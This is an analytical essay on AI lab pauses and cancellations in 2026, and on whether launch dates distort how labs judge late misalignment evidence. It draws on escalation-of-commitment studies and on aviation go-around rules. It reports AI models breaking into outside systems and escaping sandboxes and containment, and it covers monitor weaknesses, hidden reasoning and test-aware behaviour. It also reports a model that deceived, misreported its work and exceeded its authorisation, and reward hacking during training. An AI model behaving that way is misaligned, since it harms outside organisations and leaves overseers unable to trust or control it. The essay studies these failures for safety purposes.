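After OpenAI learned of the break-in, it stopped much more of its work. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it immediately halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model's outputs are scored, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. That pause was already over when the public learned of it on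 18 August. Smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but the largest planned run was still on hold.

By then OpenAI had a second reason for caution, because on 7 August it had found that Astra, a model it was developing, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. At that level a model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading lab had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over such concerns.

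OpenAI reports "great cost and delays" to its research but gives no total. The only figure it provides is that the new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. It also has not published Astra's original schedule, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delay was.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and disclosed that the company had restarted the large training run on 28 August while still holding back some smaller experiments. Two days later, OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra. Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported executives' claim that the model could mark the point at which AI equals human capabilities. OpenAI gave customers of its cybersecurity programme access first and restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of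 testers.

OpenAI had evidence that its repairs had worked. It built a simulation of the July test with tempting targets nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the break-in, went after the targets in 56% of attempts when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. In other tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful hacking requests disguised to get around its training, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

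A clean test result doesn't rule out a fairly common fault. A model that misbehaves 3% of the time will get through 100 tests without a lapse about one time in twenty. If a lab then ran it on 5,000 similar tasks, it would misbehave about 150 times. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) describes a post of 3 December in which OpenAI acknowledges this problem.

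One safeguard on Astra is a monitor that reads the model's reasoning as it works. But Сизов (2026), in *OpenAI запускає Astra, свою потужну нову модель*, reports that Astra uses a technique that hides some of that reasoning, though OpenAI played down how much. If much of it is hidden, the monitor protects less than it appears to.

These gaps make the release riskier, but they don't make it a clear case of plan continuation bias, because OpenAI had changed the model, its training and its safeguards in response to a warning. It is less clear that the research systems were ready on 28 August.

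### The pause of 20 September and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, an internal research model got onto the internet again. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the model found a gap in the filter that controls which internet addresses a program can look up, and that a kill switch failed. OpenAI describes the internet access as limited and the incident as contained.

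This time OpenAI stopped on the day of the incident. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's statement that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models on 1 October. Headlines such as KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to its agents' behaviour on government websites, which had also just come to light, but OpenAI's incident report links it to the 20 September incident.

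OpenAI used the 11 days to have teams of agents attack its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and misconfigured services that let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. They did not find an easy route out that also hid them from the company's monitors. OpenAI fixed the flaws and misconfigurations, cut the training systems off from the internet, and published an account, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October.

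That last finding is reassuring only if the monitors work. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) carries a Reuters report that METR and Redwood had found several weaknesses during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents prevent monitoring of hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

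On 28 September, while training was on hold, OpenAI said that it would not launch GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, sometimes misreported what it had done, and went beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

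According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*, GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in other ways. It wrote better, handled complex jobs by itself and was less prone to "laziness". OpenAI had faced a similar conflict with the GPT-4o update, when it gave good measurements more weight than testers' unease. Afterwards it promised that deception could block a launch, and it kept that promise with Astra. It had better evidence this time, because its tests measured the behaviour that worried it and compared the results with an earlier model's.

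By cancelling the release, OpenAI lost an October launch and a product to show at its developer conference, which was about to open. But customers already had GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI hoped to reuse the withdrawn model's base for later versions. On 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation, it released GPT-6.2 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes gains in professional work and efficiency but gives no results for the two behaviours that had led OpenAI to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, so it is hard to judge whether OpenAI had corrected them or settled for a smaller improvement.

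### Anthropic's stops, before and after its own incidents

Months before any of this became public, Anthropic discarded three days of training for a model called Mythos Preview. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed signs of reward hacking during the model's reinforcement learning in February. Reward hacking is when a model earns high scores without doing the task as intended. The model was writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Anthropic went back to a copy from before the behaviour appeared and changed the exercises that had taught it.

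By spring Anthropic was producing training exercises faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to them for about a month and flagged more than 10% for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, reinstating each only after repairing it. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams paused most new features. Training did not stop, and some flawed exercises remained in use because human reviewers had dismissed the automatic warnings as false positives. Anthropic doesn't report how often such warnings were false, so the reviewers may have had good reason to doubt them. The company suspects the remaining flaws contributed to its later incidents.

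Anthropic discovered those incidents in July, when OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to review its own tests. It examined 141,000 test runs (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*) and found that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not noticed the access.

The company halted hacking tests that could reach the internet. On 4 August the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests. Nolan (2026) describes the pause in training as a response to both sets of events. Anthropic stopped outside partners' hacking tests on unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and kept the riskier training exercises away from unreleased models for several weeks. By 31 August both kinds of test were running again with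 new safeguards and most reinforcement learning had resumed, though some exercises remained on hold until they had a manual review or a better monitor.

Anthropic and OpenAI had both looked for misbehaviour where they expected it. Anthropic's checks before release had given no sign of misalignment this severe. The security work in the spring had also focused too little on tests, especially those run by other companies. OpenAI had overlooked much the same area because it had concentrated its monitoring on its own staff's everyday use of models.

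Anthropic delayed pretraining, the expensive first stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay in an essay on 30 November, 11 days after the company's shares began trading. He said that no incident had caused it and that Anthropic wanted more time to work on safeguards. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs are continuing, which will recover part of the lost time, and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January.

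### How late the stops came

| What stopped | First warning on record | Stop | Restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on its latest models | 26 May | After 20 July | Mostly by 18 August; the largest run on 28 August |
| OpenAI's most advanced training and internal use | 20 September | 20 September | 1 October |
| The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests, date unpublished | 28 September | Replacement released on 17 November |
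| Anthropic's training of Mythos Preview | February | February | Resumed after going back three days |
| Anthropic's riskier training exercises | July | July or August | Mostly by 31 August |
| Anthropic's next pretraining | No incident | November | January at the earliest |

This record could mean that labs abandon plans when the evidence is clear, or that they stop only after outsiders are harmed and then resume as soon as they can. The summer pauses fit both readings, because the break-ins were the harm and also the clearest evidence that anything was wrong. Cases where a company had evidence before any outsider was harmed are more useful for telling the two readings apart.

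OpenAI withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra on test results alone, and Anthropic discarded three days of training because of some odd notes. In May and June, however, OpenAI had seen agents reach the internet without permission and continued. The difference may be where the evidence appeared. Somebody has to compare the results with a standard before a launch, but a research run continues unless somebody intervenes. On 27 June, the person who would have had to intervene was on call, dealing with an alarm from a test in which strange behaviour was normal.

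The stops also came easily where the labs had little to lose. GPT-6.1 Astra would have replaced a model that was already selling well enough as a flagship, and OpenAI withdrew it while lawmakers were investigating rogue agents and the company's own training was on hold. Releasing a more deceptive model that week would also have made little commercial sense. The cancellation is good evidence that measured misbehaviour can stop a launch at OpenAI, but weak evidence that it would do so when a delay might lose the company its lead.

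Anthropic's delay in November probably cost more, and it came at a sensitive time for the newly listed company. The delay is the best evidence against the claim that labs stop only after harm, but it followed a summer of incidents, and only Anthropic knows its original schedule. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) links another decision announced that day to investor pressure. Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new model to help build its successors, although Amodei had recommended 60 to 90.

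Resuming quickly is reasonable if the danger has gone, just as a crew that breaks off a bad approach is right to land ten minutes later if the second approach is good. In August the danger was still there. OpenAI restarted its largest run believing that its systems were secure, and within a month one model had reached the internet and other agents had found several more ways out. That doesn't prove the restart was unsound on the evidence OpenAI had, but the company could have run the September attacks on its own systems before 28 August. The attacks took less than two weeks, and the largest run was on hold for at least ten days after the shorter pause ended.

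OpenAI had better evidence for the restart on 1 October, because it had first searched for escape routes and removed internet access. By early December the companies had reported no general halt. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) reports on Axios interviews with more than two dozen people who knew of the discussions at the two companies. Employees said that the next models were harder to control in internal tests and that the public might never get some of them. The companies were discussing options that included keeping future models inside the labs and stopping the training of more advanced ones, but neither had adopted either option for its whole next generation.

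## Whether commitment to a release date could distort how a lab reads late evidence of misalignment

Labs have launched models despite late doubts, and OpenAI has cancelled a launch, but none of these cases settles whether a planned date can change how people read a warning. The accidents suggest how it could. Once a lab sets a release date and tells its partners, postponing becomes more expensive and more embarrassing. A worrying result then arrives late, because the complete model exists only near the end. The evidence comes in fragments, each with a possible innocent explanation, and staff explain them one at a time, as the Macondo crew did with the leaking ring and the bladder effect. By then, staff have moved from asking whether the model is safe enough to release to asking whether the evidence is bad enough to cancel. The lab ends up releasing a model it would have held back if it had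 seen the same evidence before setting a date.

### How the burden of proof can move

Suppose a lab is nine days from a launch and estimates a 1% chance that its model is seriously misaligned. An outside tester finds that the model twice claimed to have run a program when it hadn't, and staff blame a broken tool. A monitor catches the model leaving a note for whoever grades its work, and staff attribute this to a habit from training. An employee reports that the model kept going after she told it to stop, and her colleagues think her instruction was unclear.

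Suppose also that the fragments are independent and that each is three times as likely if the model is seriously misaligned as if it isn't. These are the invented numbers from the example of the driver on the mountain pass, so each fragment alone raises the chance of serious misalignment to about 3%, and all three together raise it to about 21%. The table adds two more fragments of the same strength and compares two rules for deciding.

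| Fragments counted together | Chance of a serious fault | "Release only below 5%" | "Withdraw only above 50%" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | Release | Release |
| One | 3% | Release | Release |
| Two | 8% | Postpone | Release |
| Three | 21% | Postpone | Release |
| Four | 45% | Postpone | Release |
| Five | 71% | Postpone | Withdraw |

Two people could agree on all the evidence, put the chance that the model is dangerous at 21%, and still disagree about the release, because one wants proof of safety before launching and the other wants proof of danger before stopping. Starting from a 1% chance, the evidence has to multiply the odds of danger by a little over 5 to stop the launch under the 5% rule, and by 99 under the 50% rule. A lab can move from the first rule to the second without anyone announcing it. OpenAI was already treating a launch as the default when its testers raised doubts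 about the GPT-4o update.

A 5% stopping threshold makes sense if a seriously faulty release is 20 times as bad as a delay. If partners have planned around the release date, a delay does more damage and the threshold should rise. But a delay would have to do more than four times as much damage to justify releasing at a 21% risk, and ten times as much to justify a 50% threshold. If the date has doubled the damage, the threshold is 10% and the lab should still wait.

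The rule also determines what happens when a lab knows very little. Suppose a lab estimates a 10% chance that its new, much more capable model has a serious fault. Clean test results that are three times as likely from a sound model as from a faulty one would lower that estimate to under 4%. If there is no time for the tests, the estimate stays at 10%, so the lab could release the model under the 50% rule but not under the 5% rule. Cutting testing time therefore makes a launch harder under the 5% rule and easier under the 50% rule.

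### Reports of squeezed testing

The most detailed account of a release date putting pressure on a lab's safety work concerns the original GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024. Three people familiar with the events told The Washington Post, in a story carried by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI's leaders had fixed the launch date and that members of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks. The testers did the work in one week, although employees complained. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began.

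A representative of the testing team told the newspaper that a week was enough to complete the tests but admitted that the timing was "squeezed". An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had not cut corners and had held back some of the model's audio and visual features to do more safety work. She also said it would allow more time in future.

The same representative described preparations that made the short week more defensible. In the weeks before, the team rehearsed the tests and booked human evaluators in several cities. In April he had also agreed with OpenAI's leaders that if the tests found anything alarming, the company would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. This was a good idea because OpenAI could drop the newer version and still keep its release date, which made stopping much easier. But it would have worked only for a fault that the earlier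 version didn't share, and only if staff could recognise an alarming result within the week. The team had warned the advisers who would review the results that they would have little time too.

Nobody in the story describes OpenAI explaining away a bad result, and many employees expected the model to pass. The story is therefore good evidence that a release date can limit how much a lab learns before launch, but hardly any evidence about how the lab interprets what it learns.

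In April 2025, less than a year after OpenAI promised more time, the Financial Times reported that the company had cut its testing further. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) describes a cut from months to days. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, testers had six months with GPT-4 in 2023 but now sometimes had less than a week, which a current tester called reckless. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) attributes the story to eight people familiar with the matter. These outlets were all repeating one newspaper's reporting, so their stories should count as one cue.

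Asked about the report, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated policy on dangerous capabilities. Less time doesn't always mean worse testing, since a lab can automate tests it once ran by hand, and a model that differs only slightly from its predecessor needs less examination than a new generation. The comparison with GPT-4 may therefore exaggerate the change. But people still have to investigate odd results, and a few days leaves them little time to do more than pick the most likely harmless explanation.

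The newest evidence is more favourable to the labs, because the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra shows that a lab can put test results ahead of a release date.

### Experiments on escalation of commitment

Research on escalation of commitment is closer to a lab's situation than research on pilots, because it deals with managers who have time to think and who chose the plan themselves. *The Escalation of Commitment To a Course of Action* (Staw, 1981) starts from the problem of linked decisions about "the fate of an entire course of action." A launch involves such a series of decisions, in which staff train the model, set a date, tell partners and then decide what to do about a late result.

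In the classic experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (Staw, 1976), 240 business students played a company's financial officer. Some chose which of the company's two divisions would get $10 million, while others learned that a different officer had already chosen. All of them then saw figures showing that the chosen division had since done either well or badly, and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. Students gave the chosen division more if they had chosen it themselves or if it had done badly, and the most when both were true. A lab that behaved like these students would become more committed to a launch as evidence of misalignment came in.

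That part of the result has not replicated well. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 400 people recruited online. The table shows the average amount, out of $20 million, that participants gave to the division chosen earlier, in millions of dollars.

| How the division had done | Participant had chosen it | Another officer had chosen it |
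|---|---|---|
| Well | 11.49 | 9.02 |
| Badly | 8.41 | 6.99 |

Participants again favoured their own choices, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with 0.49 in Staw's original study. This means that about 61% of the time, someone who had made the first choice would give it more money than someone who had inherited it, compared with 50% if responsibility made no difference. But bad results now made people give less, by 0.53 standard deviations, whereas in Staw's study they made people give more, by 0.55. Responsibility did not matter significantly more after bad results than after good ones. Even the people whose own choice had failed gave it less than half of the new money.

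The part that survived is a moderate preference for one's own earlier choice, and some of that preference may not be bias. Participants who picked the consumer division presumably saw merit in it and may have continued to, whereas those who inherited the choice included people who would never have made it. Staw's design can't separate loyalty to a decision from the opinion that led to it. The same problem arises in a lab, where the people who chose an early release date probably already thought well of the model.

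Other attempts have given the theory less support. *Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection (2021)* reports no escalation among 365 participants, who invested more in the more promising projects. Dhanda and colleagues suggest translation into Polish may explain an earlier failure of this kind. They also tried to repeat a different experiment, in which people decided whether to continue a bet on when a bus would arrive. They found no effect of personal responsibility.

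Experiments on sunk costs have produced more consistent results. Across 100 measured effects from studies up to 2013, the average effect was about 0.5 standard deviations, and 0.44 for decisions on whether to keep funding a project. Familiarity with economics did not reliably reduce the effect. In some of these studies, however, the project that had used more money was also closer to completion, which is a sound reason to continue. Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020), in *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, avoided that problem by having people work to earn a lottery, then offering to swap it for a plainly better one. Even so, 23% kept the worse lottery, and the tendency to overvalue what one already owns explained only about a third of this.

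None of this research tested anything much like a model release. Meyer (2012), in *Early termination of failing projects*, points out that the experiments usually describe a simple project at a single moment, and that many were run by psychologists rather than project managers. The participants had no colleagues to argue with and no upcoming launch. Researchers have also not agreed on why escalation happens. Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues (2012) wrote in *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* that, after 35 years of research, few people had tried to compare the competing explanations systematically.

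A study of drug approvals comes closer, because it involved real deadlines and real safety evidence. US law gives the drug regulator, the FDA, target dates for deciding on new medicines. Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist, and his colleagues found that many approvals came just before the deadline. The Harvard Gazette reports their conclusion that these drugs were more likely to later need new safety warnings or leave the market. The FDA's staff don't profit from approving a drug, so a deadline may be able to affect judgment without any commercial motive. But difficult applications probably take longest to review, and they would cluster near the deadline and have more safety problems later even if the reviewers judged them perfectly. Pink Sheet's *Have PDUFA Dates Increased Safety Issues?* reports that the FDA disputed the finding and was preparing a rebuttal.

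### Where the comparison with a cockpit breaks down

The Burbank captain had about a minute, with a warning sounding. A lab has days or weeks, so the workload and stress that explain much of what pilots do should matter less. Staff can sleep on a decision, repeat a test or ask an outsider. Anthropic had time to retrain Claude Opus 4 after Apollo Research's warning, and it did. But time helps only if people use it to check their explanations. The Macondo crew had three hours and never checked the bladder effect with anyone ashore.

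Unlike a pilot landing an aircraft, a lab can also proceed in stages, and it can withdraw a model if something goes wrong. Staging can make it reasonable to go ahead despite a 21% chance of a fault. Suppose a faulty release is 20 times as bad as a delay, the harm grows in proportion to the number of users, and the lab starts with 1% of them. If the trial exposes a fault nine times in ten, the expected harm is about half that of a delay, so the lab should start the trial. If it exposes a fault only one time in ten, the expected harm is almost four times that of a delay. OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update was the less useful kind of trial.

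Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it has already done, and a company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can't withdraw it at all. A model can also be dangerous before its release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were taking part in an internal test, so a staged launch would not have prevented the break-in.

Labs employ separate safety teams, whose members didn't choose the launch date. This ought to help if people cling to decisions because they are responsible for them. Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, in *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, tested this idea in a working organisation and found conditional support for having different people make the first decision and the later ones. But the separation is only partial if the safety team works to the same date as the people who chose it. At OpenAI in 2024, the safety team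 spent weeks arranging its tests around a launch date that the company's leaders had set.

The most practical objection to postponing is the number of false alarms. At a 21% chance of a fault, about four postponements in five are unnecessary, and each one delays something useful, annoys customers and makes staff less likely to believe the next warning. By the numbers above, postponing is still worthwhile, because five delays do far less harm than the one bad release they prevent. However, if all three fragments came from one faulty test environment, the lab has only one cue, the chance of a fault is 3%, and the staff who dismissed the fragments were right.

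Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found in experiments that innovation managers' willingness to persist with a project depended on whether their earlier mistake was continuing a failing project or dropping a good one too early. A lab's response to a late warning could therefore also depend on which of these mistakes it made last.

### Bias or incentive

A lab may also understand the danger and go ahead because its rivals will. Competition is then an incentive that changes what the lab wants to do, rather than a bias that changes what it believes. City AM reports that OpenAI shortened its tests while racing Google, Meta and xAI. If a delay would lose customers to those companies, stopping really does cost more. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* argues that convincing cases of organisations throwing good money after bad usually come from causes such as competition and have little to do with psychology.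 Desai and Chulkov, in *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects*, likewise needed separate models of rational and irrational escalation for computing projects that overrun.

A lab's managers may continue for other reasons that make sense for them. Cancelling a project can damage a manager's career, so a manager whose project might still succeed has a reason to continue even when the company would do better to stop. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* notes that one can't tell whether sunk costs were the cause just from the fact that someone continued, and has to look at the person's reasons.

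Even an unbiased lab can make a decision that is bad for everybody else, because outsiders bear much of the risk. Suppose again that a seriously faulty release is 20 times as bad as a delay, counting everyone affected, and that the lab bears all the harm from a delay but only a tenth of the harm from a faulty release. For the lab, the release is then only twice as bad as the delay, so its own interests lead it to the "withdraw only above 50%" rule from the table. Lawsuits, new laws and lost customers push some of the harm back onto the lab and lower its threshold, though probably not all the way to the 5% that takes everyone into account.

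The argument that rivals will release anyway is weaker than it looks. A rival's release reduces the harm a lab can prevent by waiting only if the rival's model would do the same damage. That model has its own faults, but it may not have this one. Every lab can also use the same excuse, so all of them could go ahead with releases that each would rather have postponed.

Either bias or incentive can lead a lab to launch, so the launch alone is weak evidence of which one caused it. Some other observations would be stronger evidence.

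| Observation | If the date distorts judgment | If the lab is following its incentives |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers judge the same results, and only some know the release date | Those who know the date think a fault less likely | Both groups think a fault equally likely |
| A new manager inherits the date from the person who set it | The new manager thinks a fault more likely | Both managers judge it alike |
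| Staff write down their estimates, and faults come to light later | Faults are more common than staff estimated | The estimates were about right, and the lab released anyway |
| A rival postpones its own model | Little changes | The lab becomes more willing to wait |

Comparing reviewers would be the easiest of these to arrange. A lab could give the same late results to two randomly chosen groups of staff, tell one group that the launch is in nine days and the other that there is no date yet, and ask everyone two questions: how likely is a serious fault, and should the company release? If the group with the date said 8% and the other said 21%, the date would be affecting their estimates of the risk. If both said 21% but only the group with the date wanted to launch, the date would be affecting how much risk they accept, which might be reasonable, since delays cost more once there is a date.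 Without the question about probability, the lab couldn't tell these two cases apart.

The test has some practical problems. It is hard to hide a launch date from employees, and those who don't know it may also know less about the model. Using files from older models would help if reviewers didn't recognise them. Employees who own shares in the company may also believe what suits them, whether or not they know the date, and comparing two groups of employees wouldn't reveal that. Comparing them with outside reviewers would, but outsiders may overestimate the danger because they lack context, as Apollo may have done with Claude Opus 4. The lab would have to give outsiders the same information as its own staff to find out whether a gap between them came from the insiders' wishful thinking or the outsiders' ignorance.

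## Rules set in advance for when to stop

A launch date or a nearby runway may change how people read a warning, so they could decide what counts as a reason to stop before either is close. A stopping rule is a condition that people agree on before the work begins and that requires them to stop if it is met.

Such a rule might work for two reasons. People write it while stopping is still easy, before passengers are waiting or anyone has promised a product to a partner. Later, they only have to compare a reading with a limit. The imaginary lab nine days from its launch had to judge how serious three odd results were and whether they shared a cause. If it had agreed beforehand to postpone after two unexplained cases of deception, it would only have had to count the cases.

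Some judgment remains, because staff still decide which cases are "unexplained", and people who want to launch are good at finding explanations. Rules also leave out useful information that a pilot might have, such as that the runway is long and dry when a fixed speed limit applies. A rule is better than judgment only when pressure would cause worse errors than the rule's crudeness does.

### How an approach gate works, and why pilots ignore it

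Airlines have the most experience with such rules. A gate is the height at which a crew checks whether its approach is unstable. *Examining Unstable Approaches*, from the airline trade association IATA, describes a series of gates where the checks normally cover speed, descent rate, engine power, flap and wheel position, and the path to the runway.

Campbell, Zaal and colleagues list typical limits in *Go-Around Criteria Refinement for Transport Category Aircraft*. The approach must be stable by 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, with a descent rate of no more than 1,000 feet a minute and a speed no more than 10 to 20 knots above the reference speed for landing. Some airlines use as many as eight limits, which is a lot to track in a busy cockpit.

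Crews go around on only about 3% of unstable approaches, so the rule requiring them to do so mostly fails. The usual explanation is that pilots find the limits unrealistic, and official guidance has given them some reason to. Blajev and Curtis point out that the Flight Safety Foundation's older advice required a stable approach by 500 feet, yet let a crew circling to land level its wings as late as 300 feet. A pilot could easily conclude that 300 feet was safe for every crew.

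But in Campbell and colleagues' first experiment, 34 of the 36 pilots said they were satisfied with their own airline's criteria, though they may be content with rules that nobody enforces. Blajev and Curtis themselves suspect that calling the limits unrealistic is partly a way of justifying a decision already made.

Few airlines seem to make pilots follow these rules. About half the pilots in the Presage survey said that their company reprimanded crews for landing from an unstable approach, and those who had landed from one reported little criticism afterwards. In an article from the Flight Safety Foundation, Curtis explained that pilots who don't comply "will get no feedback one way or the other". Pilots also usually learn nothing from the landing itself. AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026) reports a warning from the CAA, an aviation regulator, that crews and organisations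 can misread an uneventful landing as evidence "that the margin was acceptable".

### The Flight Safety Foundation's proposals of 2017

Blajev and Curtis proposed limits that pilots would be more likely to accept. Their main change was to separate the height at which an aircraft should be stable from the height at which the crew must abandon the landing.

| Height above the ground | What the crew checks | If the aircraft fails the check |
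|---|---|---|
| 1,000 feet, or 800 to 1,500 for some types | Flaps and wheels are set for landing | Go on only if the aircraft can be fully stable by 500 feet |
| 500 feet | All the limits | Go on only if the aircraft can be stable by 300 feet |
| 300 feet and below | All the limits | Go around without hesitation |

A crew can often work out whether the next gate is achievable. An aircraft on a normal slope covers about 1.67 nautical miles between 1,000 and 500 feet. With wheels down and flaps set for landing, it typically loses about 15 knots per mile, or about 25 knots over that distance. The Burbank crew was more than 50 knots too fast at 1,000 feet. Even at 20 knots per mile, the highest rate Blajev and Curtis allow for, an aircraft would lose only about 33 knots. The new rule would therefore have required the Burbank captain to go around at 1,000 feet, without anyone having to judge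 whether the landing might succeed.

The 300-foot gate is based on a worst case. An aircraft descending at 1,500 feet a minute, twice the normal rate, loses 25 feet a second. Its engines may need eight seconds to deliver enough power to climb, and in that time it would lose 200 feet. The calculation is cautious because the descent would slow as the power built up.

Lowering the last gate reduces false alarms. Suppose 100 aircraft are unstable at 1,000 feet, 60 of the crews would correct the problem by 500 feet, and another 25 would do so by 300 feet. A compulsory go-around at 1,000 feet would produce 100 go-arounds, 85 of them by crews who could have recovered. At 500 feet there would be 40, including 25 by crews who could have recovered, and at 300 feet only 15. In this hypothetical case, pilots could learn from an early gate that the rule is usually wrong.

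Blajev and Curtis also wanted the pilot who isn't responsible for the decision to report the aircraft's state at every gate on every approach, so that silence would be a sign of trouble. That pilot would state a plain fact, such as "not stabilized", and repeat it until the crew had fixed the problem or had to go around. A junior pilot may find it easier to state a fact than to tell a captain he is wrong. At Burbank, the first officer only pointed at the airspeed indicator. The pilot flying would answer "continue" or "roger", because answering "landing" treats the decision as made.

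They thought automatic alerts might help more than anything else. A Honeywell system starts giving spoken warnings at 450 feet and ends with "Unstable, Unstable" at 300. An Airbus system calculates whether the remaining runway is long enough and warns the crew at 400 and 200 feet. The Burbank pilots had to make that calculation in their heads. An alert sounds even if the first officer is afraid to speak up, but pilots can ignore it, as the Burbank captain did when he flew through 35 seconds of warnings. SafeTeam's *Human machine collaboration in Drones Risk Assessment* describes a simulator test in which a digital assistant for stable approaches improved compliance with go-around rules, though only a few airline pilots took part.

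Under the remaining proposals, airline managers would set a target for how often crews obey the rule, and would follow up every landing from an unstable approach without punishing the pilots. Punishment might make pilots obey, but it would also give them a reason to hide what happened and to oppose the use of flight data. The Swiss Federal Office of Civil Aviation's *Unstabilised approaches* describes similar follow-up in 2024, when airlines' safety departments analysed events with flight data and discussed them with the crews. Crews had corrected a third of the deviations rather late. There were no accidents or serious incidents, but this is weak evidence that the follow-up works, because most unstable approaches end safely anyway.

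### Testing the new limits in simulators

Campbell and colleagues, from the US aviation regulator and NASA, ran three experiments to find out whether a 300-foot gate would be safe. In the first, 36 pilots flew simulated Boeing and Airbus airliners towards a wet runway in San Francisco, in turbulence and without the autopilot. Each run began at 100, 300 or 500 feet, often with the aircraft too fast, too high, off to one side or descending too quickly. The pilots had to land even when they would normally have gone around, so that the researchers could see how well landings turned out from each starting point.

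The goal was for pilots to touch down gently near the centre line, between 1,000 and 2,000 feet past the start of the runway. Landings that began badly at 300 feet were about as good as those that began equally badly at 500, but landings from a bad start at 100 feet were clearly worse. Pilots seem to have enough time to correct an approach from 300 feet but not from 100. In the second experiment, 24 other pilots flew approaches to a shorter runway in different winds and visibility, and the wind affected their landings more than anything else did.

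The same 24 pilots returned the next day to try the new criteria. Each approach was stable at 1,000 feet, and on most runs the simulator then disturbed the aircraft's speed or path between 500 and 300 feet. The pilots had a card listing the limits and could either land or go around. They went around on 54% of all runs. The rate was 72.5% when the simulator had disturbed the speed and 35.4% when it had not.

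Of the 24 pilots, 14 found the new rule acceptable. Half would have changed the 300-foot gate, and many of those who objected to the rule preferred 500 or 1,000 feet. That many of these pilots wanted a stricter gate casts some doubt on the claim that pilots ignore the present gates because they are too strict. Campbell and colleagues kept the gate at 300 feet and added a requirement that many pilots had asked for, that the engines must not be idling. The rule also required a speed no more than 10 knots above the target, a path within two limits, and no ground-proximity warning.

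The experiments are good evidence that an average landing from 300 feet is no worse than one from 500. They are much weaker evidence about accidents, because the first two included only about 4,400 landings, counting practice runs. A type of accident that happens once in 10,000 landings would probably not have happened in either of them.

Campbell and colleagues also conclude that the same limits can apply in good and bad weather, partly because wind and visibility had little effect compared with the state of the aircraft. That is hard to reconcile with their second experiment, in which wind had the strongest effect. The target speed partly allows for wind, but a single rule for all weather needs better support.

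The researchers warn that the pilots had no passengers and no schedule, so the experiments show little about whether crews would obey the rule on a real flight. The 54% can't be compared with the 3% on ordinary flights, because the researchers set up many unstable approaches and told the pilots exactly when to go around.

Air Canada developed a version of the new scheme between 2018 and 2020, with a final limit of 200 feet, and its effect was measured on real flights.

  

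Air Canada reported a 74% fall in unstable approaches that crews continued to a landing. But the scheme began as the pandemic reduced air traffic, which may have made stable approaches easier to fly. If the airline now counts only approaches that break the 200-foot limit, part of the fall comes from the change in counting.

However, AIN reports that the CAA's data from occurrence reports and airlines showed a worsening trend. It also isn't clear how much a gate could achieve even if crews always obeyed it. AIN cites historical Flight Safety Foundation data in which unstable approaches were a factor in two thirds of approach-and-landing accidents, while IATA puts the share at 26% for 2016 to 2020. The two organisations may count differently, but only the lower figure comes with recent dates.

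### Questions to ask before the work piles up

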